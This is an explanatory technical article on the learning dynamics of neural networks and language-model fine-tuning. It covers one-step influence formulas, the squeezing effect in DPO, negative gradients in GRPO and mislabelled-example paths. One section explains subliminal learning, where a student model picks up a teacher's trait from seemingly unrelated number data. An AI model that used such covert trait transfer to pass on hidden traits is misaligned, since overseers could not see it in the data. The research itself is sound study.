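| G, the gap on the updating example | −0.8 | +0.5 | +0.3 |
| −ηKG, the change in the observing example's logits | +0.08 | −0.05 | −0.03 |
| −ηAKG, the predicted change in log-probability | +0.085 | −0.045 | −0.025 |
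| Exact change in log-probability | +0.0834 | −0.0466 | −0.0266 |

The centring step subtracts the weighted average of the logit changes, 0.3 × 0.08 − 0.4 × 0.05 − 0.3 × 0.03 = −0.005, which adds 0.005 to each entry. The observing example's probabilities move to about (0.326, 0.382, 0.292), so training on the other example has raised the probability the model gives class 1 for the observing example, whatever its label is.

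The last row assumes a model that gives each input fixed scores and trains only a bias vector, with one entry per class, which it adds to every input's scores. K is then exactly the identity, so the logits change by exactly −ηG, and the whole error comes from the curvature of the softmax. At η = 0.1 the error is about 0.0016 in every class. At η = 1 the formula predicts a change of +0.85 for class 1, but the true change is +0.676, an error of 0.174. Making the learning rate ten times larger therefore makes the error about 109 times larger, close to the factor of 100 that an η² error would give.

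### What is exact and what needs a small step

A, K and G are exact at the current parameters. The derivation doesn't assume a wide network, random initialization or the kernel regime. Its only approximation is the Taylor expansion in the third line. Ren and Sutherland give its error as O(η²‖J(x_u)‖²), and argue that the gradients in J(x_u) stay bounded in practice because training does not diverge and practitioners often clip large gradients.

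Writing out the remainder shows what the O hides. The gap G is never longer than √2, so the parameters move by at most √2 η‖J(x_u)‖. If the log-probabilities on x_o have second derivatives of size at most M along the way, Taylor's theorem bounds the error in each class by

Mη²‖J(x_u)‖²

Bounded gradients on the updating example limit only the length of the step. The error bound also depends on M, which measures the curvature of the log-probabilities on the observing example, and clipping doesn't control M. When clipping takes effect, it shrinks the step, so the η in the formula has to shrink with it. ReLU networks have kinks where no second derivative exists, and if a step crosses one, the error can be of order η rather than η². Ren requires only that the network be differentiable around the current parameters, and mentions smoothed versions of ReLU as one remedy.

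The formula provably holds in the limit as η goes to zero, with M and the gradients bounded. At a particular learning rate, it is an approximation of unknown accuracy, because nobody computes M for a real network. It is least reliable for pairs of examples that hardly influence each other, because when AKG is close to zero, the η² terms can be larger than the leading term and the predicted sign may be wrong.

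Experiments suggest that the first-order expansion is often accurate. In *Deep Learning Through A Telescoping Lens*, Jeffares, Curth and van der Schaar (2024) trained a three-layer ReLU network with 200 neurons per layer to distinguish handwritten 3s from 5s, using 1,000 images. At every step, they used the gradients at the current parameters to compute the first-order change in the network's output on 1,000 test images. They added up these changes and compared the total with the actual change in output. At small learning rates the average difference was negligible, even though the total included the errors from every step and the network's output had kinks, where it isn't differentiable. A single expansion around the starting parameters had errors orders of magnitude larger.

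The accuracy of the approximation in these runs depended on the learning rate. AdamW, a variant of Adam, needed a smaller learning rate than SGD because it rescales the gradients and so takes larger steps at the same learning rate. The basic AKG formula describes only plain SGD. With momentum, part of each step comes from earlier examples, and with Adam, the rescaling changes the inner product that defines K.

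*Tensor Programs IIb* (2021) argues that, in the kernel regime, the error of the one-step kernel formula vanishes as the network's width goes to infinity, after any number of SGD steps. The relevant internal vectors hardly move from their initial values, so curvature causes little error. In a network that learns features, the step has to be small to keep the error small.

### A step on a handwritten 4

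Ren and Sutherland illustrate the formula with LeNet, a small convolutional network, on MNIST, a standard dataset of handwritten digits. They take one SGD step on an image of a "4" and compare the network's predictions on other images before and after.

The step raises the probability of class 4 on another image of a "4". It also raises that probability on an image of a "9", where class 4 is the wrong answer, and changes almost nothing on an image of a "0". G is the same in all three cases because the updating example is the same, so the differences must come from K and A. Ren and Sutherland attribute them mainly to K. A "9" looks more like a "4" than a "0" does, and the network's gradients on a "9" are correspondingly more similar to its gradients on a "4".

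The demonstration used a large learning rate to make the changes visible, but the first-order formula is least accurate when the learning rate is large. The results therefore support the qualitative pattern but do not test the formula's numerical accuracy.

It also doesn't show that the network has learned this notion of similarity. For a linear classifier that multiplies the pixels by a weight matrix, K is x_o·x_u times the identity. If images of "4" and "9" share more ink than images of "4" and "0", a linear classifier would produce a similar pattern with no hidden features. The tangent kernel of a trained network can measure more than shared ink, but a comparison of three digits that differ so plainly in shape can't show whether the pattern comes from learned features or shared ink.

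### K can turn the push as well as scale it

When Ren and Sutherland call two examples similar, they usually mean that K has a large Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of its squared entries. This reduces K's C² entries to one number, and the three-class example shows how much information this can lose. Each matrix in the table below has a Frobenius norm of √3, and everything else is as before.

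| K | Class 1 | Class 2 | Class 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identity | +0.085 | −0.045 | −0.025 |
| Minus the identity | −0.085 | +0.045 | +0.025 |
| Identity with its first two rows swapped | −0.058 | +0.072 | −0.038 |
| Every row equal to (1, 0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If the matrix is minus the identity, a step towards class 1 on one example pushes the prediction on the other example away from class 1. The matrix with swapped rows pushes that prediction towards class 2. The matrix with equal rows raises all three logits by the same amount, and the centring removes the whole effect. A matrix with a large norm can therefore improve the other prediction, worsen it or leave it unchanged.

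The norm of K provides an upper bound, because the length of the first-order change is at most η‖A‖‖K‖‖G‖. A small norm therefore rules out a large first-order effect when the other factors are moderate. The norm doesn't determine the direction of an effect, and it can't be used to rank effects reliably unless the matrices have a similar structure. It also can't be used to explain why one example affects another more than the reverse at the same parameters, because exchanging the two examples only transposes K, which leaves its norm unchanged.

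Ren acknowledges in his thesis that K can change the direction of the update, that most of his analysis nevertheless uses only K's norm, and that a more detailed treatment is necessary. In their language-model experiments, where computing K takes too much compute, Ren and Sutherland estimate a lower bound on its norm from the observed changes and record the average sign of those changes separately. Checking the sign is sensible, but it means measuring after the step something the formula was supposed to predict.

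### Forces without inertia

Much of the reasoning in Ren's thesis, subtitled *Force Analysis of Deep Neural Networks*, treats the three factors like the parts of a force diagram. The force starts from the gap G, which is large when the network is confidently wrong about the updating example and close to zero when it has fitted that example. K transmits the force to the observing example, A centres it, and log p(x_o) moves as a result. Forces from different training examples add up, so the first-order change for a minibatch is the average of −ηAKG over its examples.

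Measuring the effect of a single training step helps show which examples compete. In the MNIST case, training on images of "4" pushes the prediction for a "9" towards class 4, while training on other images of "9" pushes it towards class 9. An analyst can compare the strength of these two effects at that point in training.

*The Principles of Deep Learning Theory* (2021) describes the kernel as more like a Hamiltonian than a kernel, because it determines how observable quantities such as the network's outputs evolve. In physics, a Hamiltonian is the function that determines how a system changes over time. This description fits the matrix K better than the word "similarity" does, because a change has a direction as well as a size.

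Ren points out that his framework, unlike Newtonian mechanics, has no inertia. In Newton's mechanics, a force changes an object's velocity, and the object keeps moving after the force stops. In plain SGD, the force determines the displacement, so if every gap fell to zero, all predictions would stop changing immediately. An object dragged through thick syrup would be a closer comparison. Ren suggests that the momentum terms in optimizers such as Adam might supply inertia, but he leaves this for later work.

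The force has ten dimensions for MNIST, one per digit, and for a language model it has one for every token in the vocabulary. Intuition about pushing objects in three dimensions is a poor guide here, because lowering one probability must raise others, and the centring determines which.

Newton's third law fails as well. If the network has already fitted x_u but not x_o, then G is near zero on x_u, so a step on x_u barely changes the prediction on x_o. A step on x_o can still change the prediction on x_u substantially. Unlike separate objects, the predictions all move because of the same change in the parameters, so nobody can push one and hold the others still.

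### Moving the features instead of the prediction

The same derivation works for quantities inside the network. Ren, Guo and colleagues (2023), in *How to prepare your task head for finetuning*, split a pretrained network into a backbone, which turns an input into a feature vector h(x), and a task head, which turns the features into logits. They then track the features. For a full-batch step on N examples,

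Δh(x_o) = −(η/N) Σₙ K_h(x_o, xₙ) D(xₙ)ᵀ G(xₙ) + O(η²)

K_h is the tangent kernel of the backbone alone. D contains the derivatives of the logits with respect to the features, and for a linear head it is the head's weight matrix. G is the gap between prediction and label, as before. A does not appear because features don't have to sum to one. Ren and colleagues call D the direction term and G the energy term.

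The same analysis applies to a common recipe in which practitioners attach a new, randomly initialized head to a pretrained backbone, train only the head for a while (head probing), and then fine-tune everything. Head probing leaves the features unchanged but reduces G, the gap between the prediction and the label. The average length of G when fine-tuning begins is called the "energy". For an example with p = (0.2, 0.5, 0.3) and label 1, G has length 0.99. If probing changes the prediction to (0.9, 0.06, 0.04), the length falls to 0.12.

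Ren and colleagues bound the average distance that the features move during T steps of fine-tuning by c times this initial energy. They prove this by summing the one-step formula over the run and replacing each factor with its largest possible size. The proof assumes that the backbone kernel stays nearly fixed with norm at most C₁, that the linear head has norm at most C₂, and that the gap keeps shrinking. They also drop the η² terms, which gives c = ηC₁C₂T. They call c a constant, but it grows with the length of the run, so doubling T doubles the bound even if the features have stopped moving. They describe the bound as loose, and it supports a trend better than any numerical prediction.

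A model with one feature h and one head weight w shows why energy alone isn't enough to predict how a feature moves. Let the prediction be wh, with target 1 and squared error, and start with h = 1 and w = 0. The gap has size 1, but the first step doesn't move the feature, because its gradient is w times the gap, which is zero. The feature starts to change only after the head has moved, and under gradient flow it ends at about 1.27. Starting from w = 0.5 instead halves the initial gap, and the feature ends at about 1.20. Less energy leads to less movement in this example, but the first step from w = 0 would wrongly suggest that the feature never adapts.

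The direction term also changes during real fine-tuning. Ren and colleagues found that without head probing, the head's weights shift a lot early in fine-tuning and can therefore push the features in inconsistent directions. After 1,024 epochs of probing (an epoch is one pass over the training data), the direction changed only a little. Using a kernel-regime approximation for a two-layer linear model, they also derived that as the initial energy increases, the features move further from where they started, but their length first grows and then shrinks. Moderate energy stretches the features roughly along their original direction, while high energy turns them.

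This suggests stopping head probing early. In 2022, Kumar and colleagues recommended training the head to convergence so that a random head would not distort good features. Ren and colleagues argued that training to convergence leaves too little energy when the features need to adapt. They varied the number of probing epochs from 0 to 200, chose the best number on validation data, and measured test accuracy after fine-tuning.

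| Pretraining and new task | No probing | 200 epochs | Chosen by validation |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet without labels (MoCo), then flower species | 77.0% | 84.9% | 86.8% |
| CIFAR-10 with labels, then flower species | 60.7% | 44.0% | 63.7% |
| ImageNet with labels, then STL10 (ten kinds of object) | 97.5% | 97.4% | 97.7% |

The chosen value beat both extremes in all ten tabulated combinations of pretraining and task, including one with molecules instead of images. Its advantage over the better extreme ranged from 0.07 to 3.0 percentage points. The search included both extremes, so the chosen value was unlikely to do much worse than either. The second row is more informative, because long probing lost almost 17 points when the pretrained features suited the new task badly.

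A second experiment changed the energy without changing the length of probing. Ren and colleagues trained the head on softened labels, which mix 90% of the true label with 10% of a uniform distribution, and then fine-tuned on ordinary labels, so a gap between the head's predictions and the ordinary labels remained even after the head had converged. For a network pretrained on labelled ImageNet images and moved to STL10, the squared distance the features moved rose from 6.7 to 9.3, and validation accuracy from 97.6% to 97.9%. When they used softened labels in both stages, the extra gap disappeared and the results returned almost to the baseline.

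Reversing the order, with ordinary labels for the head and softened ones for fine-tuning, moved the features furthest (a squared distance of 13.9), but accuracy fell to 97.0%. The gap now pointed away from the labels because the head had become more confident than the softened targets.

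## One-step guarantees in language-model fine-tuning

A language model is a classifier that runs once for every token (a word or part of a word). Given the text so far, it assigns a probability to each token in its vocabulary, which often has more than 50,000 entries. When people fine-tune a model on a written response, the model predicts each token from the earlier tokens in that response rather than from tokens it generated. Ren and Sutherland could therefore extend the one-step formula to language models by adding up the contributions of the response's tokens.

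That formula estimates the size of a change, while two theorems about fine-tuning guarantee its direction. One covers an update that makes an output less likely, and the other an update that trains a student model to imitate a teacher. Both theorems are correct, but they apply to a single step under conditions that real fine-tuning breaks, so only experiments can show how well they predict a full run.

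### Pushing down an unlikely output

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) raises the probability of the responses in its training set. Preference tuning and reinforcement learning also use negative gradients, updates that lower the probability of a particular output. Ren and Sutherland analyse such an update in a simplified model where the feature vector h is fixed and training changes only the readout matrix W, which produces the logits Wh.

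An ordinary SGD step on label y changes the logits by −η‖h‖²(p − e_y). A negative gradient reverses the sign, so the logit of y falls by η‖h‖²(1 − p_y) and every other logit i rises by η‖h‖²pᵢ. Among the other outputs, the logits of the most likely ones therefore increase the most.

Suppose a model gives four outputs probabilities p = (0.70, 0.20, 0.08, 0.02), and one gradient step lowers the probability of the last output, with η = 1 and a feature vector of length one. The logits change by +0.70, +0.20, +0.08 and −0.98, and the probabilities become about (0.806, 0.140, 0.050, 0.004). Output 4 loses less than 0.016, because its probability was only 0.02 to begin with, but output 1 gains 0.106. Most of that gain comes from outputs 2 and 3, which the update did not target. Ren and Sutherland call this shift toward the most likely output the squeezing effect.

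They prove two guarantees:

1. The penalized output becomes less likely. Its logit falls while no other logit does.
2. The most likely of the other outputs becomes more likely. No logit rises by more than this one, and the penalized logit falls.

Neither argument uses a Taylor expansion, so both guarantees hold at any step size as long as the features stay fixed. In stating the second guarantee, Ren and Sutherland also say that the lost probability goes "largely" to this favourite, but they prove only that the favourite gains. If all outputs start out equally likely, for example, the lost probability is split equally among the others.

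For the remaining outputs, they describe three trends that carry no guarantee. Likely outputs tend to gain and unlikely ones to lose. A more peaked distribution squeezes harder. Penalizing a less likely output also squeezes harder. A first-order expansion shows where these trends come from. For an output i other than y, the log-probability changes by about

η‖h‖²(pᵢ + p_y − Σⱼ pⱼ²)

so output i gains only if pᵢ exceeds Σⱼ pⱼ² − p_y. The sum of squares is large when the distribution is peaked, and subtracting a tiny p_y hardly reduces it. In the example the bar is about 0.52, which only output 1 clears. The table shows how much depends on which output the update penalizes.

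| Penalized output | Output 1 | Output 2 | Output 3 | Output 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (start) | 0.700 | 0.200 | 0.080 | 0.020 |
| Output 1 | 0.596 | 0.281 | 0.100 | 0.023 |
| Output 2 | 0.877 | 0.056 | 0.054 | 0.013 |
| Output 4 | 0.806 | 0.140 | 0.050 | 0.004 |

Penalizing output 1 makes all the other outputs gain. The last two rows show that the third trend does not always hold. Output 4 is less likely than output 2, so penalizing it should raise the favourite more, but the favourite gains 0.106, compared with 0.177 from penalizing output 2.

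The effect can be drastic when there are more outputs. In a simulation with 50 outputs, Ren and Sutherland lowered the probability of one output from about 10⁻⁵. The probability of the most likely output rose sharply, and the probabilities of all the others fell, including three that had been fairly likely.

The source of the penalized responses therefore matters. On-policy methods sample responses from the model they are training, so those responses tend to be likely under it. Off-policy methods use responses that people or other models wrote in advance, and these may have very low probability under the model being trained.

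### Preferred answers that lose probability

DPO usually works off-policy. For a preferred answer y⁺ and a rejected answer y⁻ to the same prompt, its loss is

−log σ( β log[π(y⁺)/π_ref(y⁺)] − β log[π(y⁻)/π_ref(y⁻)] )

Here π is the probability under the current model, π_ref is the probability under a frozen copy from before DPO, β is a positive constant, and σ is the logistic function, which maps any number into the range from 0 to 1. The gradient pushes the log-probability of y⁺ up and that of y⁻ down with equal weight, and this weight shrinks as the model learns to separate the two.

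The one-step theorem does not directly predict squeezing in DPO because the updates for y⁺ and y⁻ have equal weight. Ren shows in his thesis that if both answers are single tokens after the same prompt, the p terms in the two updates cancel, so only the logits of y⁺ and y⁻ change. In the four-output example, raising output 3 while lowering output 4 at η = 1 gives probabilities of about (0.622, 0.178, 0.193, 0.007). The probability of the preferred output more than doubles, while that of the most likely output falls.

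Full DPO runs look quite different. Ren and Sutherland fine-tuned Pythia models with 410 million to 2.8 billion parameters and Qwen1.5 models with 0.5 and 1.8 billion. They drew 5,000 training examples from each of two preference datasets, Anthropic-HH and UltraFeedback. For 500 of those examples, they regularly measured the log-probabilities of the preferred answer, the rejected answer and a dozen other kinds of response, such as rephrasings, answers to other questions and shuffled words.

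During supervised fine-tuning, the preferred answers kept gaining probability. Rephrasings gained slightly at first and then lost, while shuffled words lost from the start. Ren and Sutherland attribute this to two opposing effects. Training on an answer also raises the probability of similar answers, but this effect weakens as the model fits the training answer, and the probabilities of all responses must sum to one.

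Less intuitively, the preferred answer to one training question kept gaining probability as a response to another. Ren and Sutherland suggest that this could explain a type of hallucination in which a model answers one question with phrases it learned from another. They measured the probability the models assigned to these mismatched answers, but not how often the models generated them, so the explanation remains a hypothesis.

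During DPO, the preferred answers gained probability at first and then lost it. The rejected answers lost probability faster, so the gap between the two kept growing, as the loss requires. Rephrased and word-shuffled versions also became less likely. Ren and Sutherland summed the log-probabilities of the model's most likely token at each position of the preferred answer to find out where the probability had gone. This total rose from −113 to −63 within eight epochs, whereas the log-probability of the preferred answer had risen only from −130 to −90 during SFT.

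These results fit the squeezing effect, but they don't isolate it. The second guarantee concerns the output that was most likely before the update, but Ren and Sutherland picked the most likely token again at each measurement. Their total therefore shows that the predictions became more peaked, but not that the tokens that were most likely at the start became more likely.

Ren points out that the positive and negative updates cancel only near the beginning of two answers, where the answers share the same context. After the answers diverge, the updates act on different feature vectors and no longer cancel. To test whether squeezing could then accumulate, he used a toy model that predicts each token from the previous one, with 16 tokens and frozen random features. The positive and negative training sequences were random and equally long. Positive updates alone made the predictions flatter,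 but adding equally strong negative updates made them more peaked.

If squeezing is worst when the rejected answer is unlikely, making that answer more likely before DPO should help. To test this, Ren and Sutherland ran SFT on both the preferred and the rejected answers, followed by ordinary DPO. On 1,000 test prompts, they compared the resulting Qwen1.5-1.8B model with one trained by the usual procedure, using two other language models as judges.

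| DPO epochs | Win rate, GPT-3.5 Turbo as judge | Win rate, Claude 3 Haiku as judge |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 47% | 47% |
| 2 | 65% | 52% |
| 4 | 69% | 60% |
| 6 | 67% | 54% |

The most likely tokens also gained less probability during DPO, as the theory predicts. But the new procedure doubles the number of answers in the SFT stage, which might help for other reasons. The comparison also leaves out degenerate responses such as endless repetition, the main harm that Ren and Sutherland expect from squeezing. The win rates are therefore decent evidence that the procedure works, but weaker evidence that it works for the proposed reason.

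### When the features move

The squeezing model holds the features fixed. If the features can change, a preferred answer can lose probability for a different reason. In *Unintentional Unalignment*, Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) use the term "likelihood displacement" for a fall in the preferred answer's probability. They found that the probability can move to answers with the opposite meaning. In one of their examples, training a model to prefer "No" to "Never" can make "Yes" much more likely.

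This can happen in a model with a single feature h, where the logits are h for "No", 2h for "Never" and −h for "Yes". Lowering h is the only way to raise "No" relative to "Never", but it raises "Yes" even more. A paired update with equal weights and η = 1 changes h by 1 − 2 = −1. Starting from h = 1, two such updates give the following probabilities.

| Updates | h | "No" (preferred) | "Never" (rejected) | "Yes" |
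|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.26 | 0.71 | 0.04 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| 2 | −1 | 0.11 | 0.04 | 0.84 |

The first update makes the preferred answer, "No", more likely, but the second makes it less likely than at the start, which a check of only the first update would miss. The DPO loss still falls at every step because the ratio of "No" to "Never" keeps rising.

Razin and colleagues trained language models to refuse unsafe prompts and found that displacement could make the models less aligned instead. Their theory attributes this to preferred and rejected answers being too similar. From it they derived the centered hidden embedding similarity (CHES) score, which measures the similarity of the two answers' hidden features. Removing the training examples with the highest length-adjusted scores prevented the failure. Unlike the squeezing analysis, this diagnosis depends on how similar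 the two answers are, so making the rejected answer more likely would not necessarily fix the problem.

### Negative gradients in reinforcement learning

GRPO works on-policy, which should reduce squeezing. For each question, the model generates a group of responses, and a checker gives each one a reward of 1 if it is correct and 0 otherwise. To compute a response's weight, GRPO subtracts the group's average reward from the response's reward and divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. If two of eight responses are correct, each correct response gets a weight of about +1.73 and each incorrect one about −0.58. Every token in a response has the same weight, so GRPO penalizes the correct steps of a failed solution as strongly as its mistakes.

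In *On the Effect of Negative Gradient in Group Relative Deep Reinforcement Optimization*, Deng, Ren and colleagues (2025) reset the model to its initial weights for every question, applied one GRPO update and measured the average change in the log-probability of the correct responses. On some questions the log-probability barely rose, and on others it fell. When they ignored the incorrect responses, the gains were usually much larger, though on some questions they were smaller.

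The worst-affected questions tended to have incorrect responses that were nearly right. One question asked how many numbers the odd numbers and the primes below 30 have in common. An incorrect response listed the primes correctly but then left out 29 and answered eight instead of nine. Penalizing that response also penalizes the reasoning it shares with the correct ones.

Deng and colleagues used a gradient-flow analysis to derive a score for this harm, treating the feature vector of each context as a free parameter. Under this assumption, penalizing a token does more harm to a token in a correct response when the two have similar feature vectors and similar prediction errors. The score multiplies these two similarities, sums the products over the incorrect responses, and subtracts the corresponding sum over the correct ones. It omits the part of the harm that depends on the readout vectors,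 which is responsible for the "Yes" example above.

The researchers ranked 57 competition questions by this score and by the measured change for a 1.5-billion-parameter DeepSeek model. The ten highest-scoring questions included five of the ten worst affected, an overlap of 50%, compared with 17.5% expected by chance. For Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, on 47 other questions, the overlap was 60%, compared with 21.3% by chance. The score therefore helps predict the effect of the next update, although it missed about half of the ten worst cases for each model. Both rankings concern the first update, so these results don't test whether the score predicts anything about a full run.

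The benchmark results come closer to that test. Deng and colleagues trained models with a modified GRPO that reduces the penalty on the tokens with the most harmful scores, then averaged accuracy over five mathematics benchmarks.

| Model and training data | Before training | GRPO | Reduced penalties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, MATH | 9.46 | 11.72 | 12.66 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, MATH | 23.06 | 26.96 | 28.48 |
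| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, MATH | 19.10 | 41.14 | 41.94 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, DeepScaleR | 19.10 | 37.80 | 39.60 |
| Qwen2.5-3B, MATH | 31.36 | 33.88 | 36.30 |

The average improved in all five comparisons, but it weights every benchmark equally, even though AIME24 has only 30 questions and AMC only 40. In the third row, one more correct answer on AIME24 accounts for 0.68 of the 0.80-point gain. In the last row, five more correct answers on AMC contribute 2.5 points, more than the whole net gain. The consistent improvement is encouraging, but the individual differences are too small to rely on.

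The version of GRPO that ignores incorrect responses usually raises the probability of the correct responses the most in a single update. After full training of Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, however, this version gave an average accuracy of 39.84 on new questions, slightly below the 41.14 for ordinary GRPO. Ren notes that greater confidence in certain correct responses need not mean better reasoning, and he lists this gap between confidence and capability as the main limitation of his framework for language models.

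*On Group Relative Policy Optimization Collapse in Agent Search* (2025) extends the analysis to models that use tools, such as a search engine, partway through a response. According to its theorem, the harm is worse when incorrect responses resemble correct ones or when the model assigned them low probability. The second condition matches the third squeezing trend. On-policy sampling makes low-probability responses rarer, but a long response can still contain low-probability tokens.

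### Does reinforcement learning sharpen predictions by itself?

Researchers have also observed that reinforcement learning makes a model's responses less diverse. In *Learning Dynamics in RL Post-Training for Language Models*, Tomihari (2026) looks for the cause in the language model's tangent kernel, which splits into two parts. The representation part is the inner product of two contexts' feature vectors times the identity matrix, and the gradient part covers changes to the features.

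Tomihari proves that if all these inner products are positive and the model gets a positive reward for a sampled token, the representation part raises the log-probability of that token more than any other, in every context. This holds because multiplying by a positive number doesn't change which entry of the update is largest, and the centring step subtracts the same amount from every entry. The assumption about inner products is plausible, since the average cosine similarity between feature vectors was 0.61 in Pythia-2.8B and 0.66 in Qwen2.5-3B, and even the lowest measured values were positive.

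Tomihari then argues that rewarding sampled tokens makes the model more confident, since most of them already have high probability. This doesn't follow from the proposition alone. If every response earned the same positive reward, the expected update would be zero, because the model samples each token with exactly the probability it predicts. Frequent small updates towards likely tokens would balance rare large updates towards unlikely ones. A systematic increase in confidence therefore needs another cause, such as higher rewards for responses that are already likely. Chance can also sharpen the predictions when the model samples only a few responses per question.

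In Tomihari's experiments, confidence rose during reinforcement learning, and the readout matrix finished changing before the other parameters did. Tomihari therefore proposes training the readout first and then the whole model, as in head probing, and reports that this speeds up optimization.

### Imitating a teacher from the same starting point

The other theorem comes from *Subliminal Learning* (Cloud, Le and colleagues, 2025), which found that a student model can pick up a trait from a teacher by training on data that seems unrelated to the trait. In the basic experiment, as described in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026), researchers prompt the teacher to be obsessed with cats and then have it continue sequences of numbers. After fine-tuning on these numbers, the student sometimes shares the obsession, although the data never mentions cats.

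To see why this might happen, suppose the teacher and student both start with parameters θ₀. The teacher takes a small gradient step on a loss L_T, which represents the trait, and reaches θ₀ + εd, where d = −∇L_T(θ₀). The student then takes one step with learning rate α to reduce half the squared difference between its outputs and the teacher's, averaged over any set of inputs. J(x) is the matrix of output gradients at θ₀. The following argument is to leading order in ε.

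1. On an input x, the teacher's output differs from the student's by εJ(x)d.
2. The student's step is therefore Δ = αεMd, where M is the average of J(x)ᵀJ(x) over the inputs.
3. The inner product of the two models' directions is d·Δ = αε times the average of ‖J(x)d‖², which cannot be negative.
4. The student's step changes the trait loss by ∇L_T·Δ = −d·Δ, which cannot be positive.

If the teacher's step changes its outputs on the training inputs to first order, then for small enough ε the student's step lowers the trait loss. The student also gets closer to the teacher in parameter space if α is below 2 divided by the largest eigenvalue of M. This is the same threshold as for the parabola, because M is the Hessian of the imitation loss to leading order. The proof does not require the inputs to be related to the trait.

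The shared starting point is essential. Suppose the teacher and student are linear models f(x) = θ·x with two parameters, where the input (0, 1) represents a question about the trait and (1, 1) represents a number sequence. The teacher starts at (0, 0) and moves to (0, 0.1), so it outputs 0.1 for both inputs. A student that also starts at (0, 0) and takes one step on the number sequence with α = 0.5 moves to (0.05, 0.05). Its output for the trait question rises from 0 to 0.05, halfway to the teacher's.

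If the student starts at (1, 0) instead, its answer to the trait question is still 0, but its answer to the number sequence is 1, so the step moves it to (0.55, −0.45). Its answer to the trait question falls to −0.45, away from the teacher's. The trait contributes +0.05 to this change, as before, but the mismatch between the starting points contributes −0.5.

The experiments of Cloud and colleagues show the same dependence on initialization. GPT-4.1 nano named the owl as its favourite animal 12% of the time before fine-tuning, and more than 60% of the time after fine-tuning on numbers generated by an owl-loving copy of itself. When the teacher and student came from different base models, the trait usually did not transfer. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, which reportedly share an initialization, were an exception.

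Cloud and colleagues also tested a small image classifier. The teacher learned to recognize handwritten digits. Using images of random noise, the student learned only to match three extra teacher outputs that had no assigned meaning. The student then classified more than half of real test digits correctly, but only if it shared the teacher's initialization. Test accuracy is stronger evidence than a shift in probabilities because it measures an ability directly.

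In the language-model experiments, however, most of the theorem's assumptions fail. Prompting the teacher doesn't change its weights, so there is no gradient step and no direction d. The theorem would apply if a small weight change could reproduce the prompt's effect on the outputs, but that is an extra assumption. The student trains on filtered text samples rather than on the teacher's exact outputs. It also takes many steps, and only the first begins at the shared starting point. With an optimizer such as Adam, the inner product in step 3 can even become negative if the optimizer rescales the teacher's and student's steps differently.

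Even where the theorem applies, it gives only the direction of the effect, not its size. A step could lower the trait loss by a negligible amount and leave every answer unchanged, so the theorem can't predict when a trait will become visible.

Later work suggests that this depends heavily on the training data and the fine-tuning method. Schrodi and colleagues (2025) reproduced the transfer with Gemma-3-4B-it. They traced it largely to a small number of tokens where teachers with different traits would choose differently, and found that paraphrasing the prompts was usually enough to suppress it. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* attributes the effect to low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a form of fine-tuning that saves memory by training small added matrices and leaving the original weights unchanged. It focuses on models with public weights because OpenAI doesn't disclose how its fine-tuning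 service works.

The theorem applies to any set of trainable parameters, including LoRA's, provided the teacher and student train the same ones from the same initial values. If a trait transfers with LoRA but not when all the weights are trainable, the theorem can still be true, but the difference must come from the size of the effect or how it accumulates over many steps.

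## Adding up one-step effects over a training run

An influence that is tiny in one step can build up over thousands of steps, or later steps can cancel it. Both happen when a training example is mislabelled. Early in training, similar examples with correct labels pull the network's prediction for that example towards the right answer. Later, the example's own wrong label pulls the prediction back. Ren calls the result a "zig-zag" learning path.

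### Neighbours first, own label later

A small linear model with ten training inputs shows the mechanism. Each input has length one, and any two have an inner product of 0.9, so K is 1 for an example with itself and 0.9 for any two different examples. Nine examples have target +1, and the tenth, which is mislabelled, has target −1. Gradient descent starts from zero and minimizes ½‖u − y‖² with η = 0.1. In each step, every example moves the tenth prediction by η times K times its remaining error, where K is taken between that example and the tenth.

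| Steps taken | Tenth prediction | Next pull from the nine neighbours | Next pull from its own label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | +0.810 | −0.100 |
| 2 | 0.758 | +0.164 | −0.176 |
| 59 | −0.005 | +0.090 | −0.099 |
| 300 | −0.912 | +0.008 | −0.009 |

The prediction rises to 0.758 in two steps, then falls, crossing zero at step 59 and slowly approaching −1. At step 59, the wrong label's one-step effect on the prediction is about as large as it was at the start, but the neighbours' effect is only a ninth as large because the model has nearly fitted them. The model is linear, so adding up the one-step effects reproduces the whole path exactly.

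For a neural network, Ren adds up the one-step formula over an epoch and separates the example's own contribution from everyone else's:

Δ log p(x_o) ≈ −η A(x_o) [ K(x_o, x_o) G(x_o) + Σ_{u≠o} K(x_o, x_u) G(x_u) ]

This treats A and K as constant for the epoch. Ren and colleagues had tested the idea in their 2022 work on supervisory signals. They used three classes of random 30-dimensional points, for which they could calculate the true probability of each class at each point. Predictions on easy examples moved straight to the label. When the label was unlikely for that point, the prediction first approached the true probabilities, then turned away and moved to the label.

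They then changed the labels of 1,000 of the 50,000 training images in CIFAR-10 and trained ResNet18, a standard image classifier. At the start, the network's top guess matched the correct label on about 10% of those images, the rate expected by chance. This rose to around 70% by the time early stopping would have ended the run, then fell to zero by the end of training because the network had memorized the wrong labels.

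The paths of individual images were much messier on CIFAR-10 than on the synthetic data. The raw predictions scattered almost everywhere, and the zig-zag appeared only after Ren and colleagues took a moving average. The averaged predictions recovered over 80% of the original labels, so the researchers tried using them as targets to train a second network. On TinyImageNet, a harder set of photographs, with 20% of the labels changed, this raised test accuracy from 30.5% to 40.8%, compared with 36.6% when the targets were an early-stopped network's predictions without averaging.

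This is good evidence for the path itself, but the evidence for the mechanism is less direct on CIFAR-10. The recovered labels there show which way the predictions moved but don't separate the neighbours' pull from other causes. The explanation also depends on most neighbours having correct labels. Consistent with this, the advantage of the averaged predictions faded when Ren and colleagues corrupted a very large share of the labels.

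### Does the kernel hold still?

Updates on similar examples keep pushing predictions in the same direction only if examples that the network treats as similar early in training stay similar. Ren checked this on MNIST by tracking the norm of K between pairs of digits for about 1,000 epochs. After a messy first 30 epochs, the norms still changed a lot, but their ranking stayed fairly stable, so a digit that responded strongly to training on "4" generally continued to. The effect of the similarity between "4" and "9" therefore had time to accumulate, and it appeared in the network's predictions before fading near convergence.

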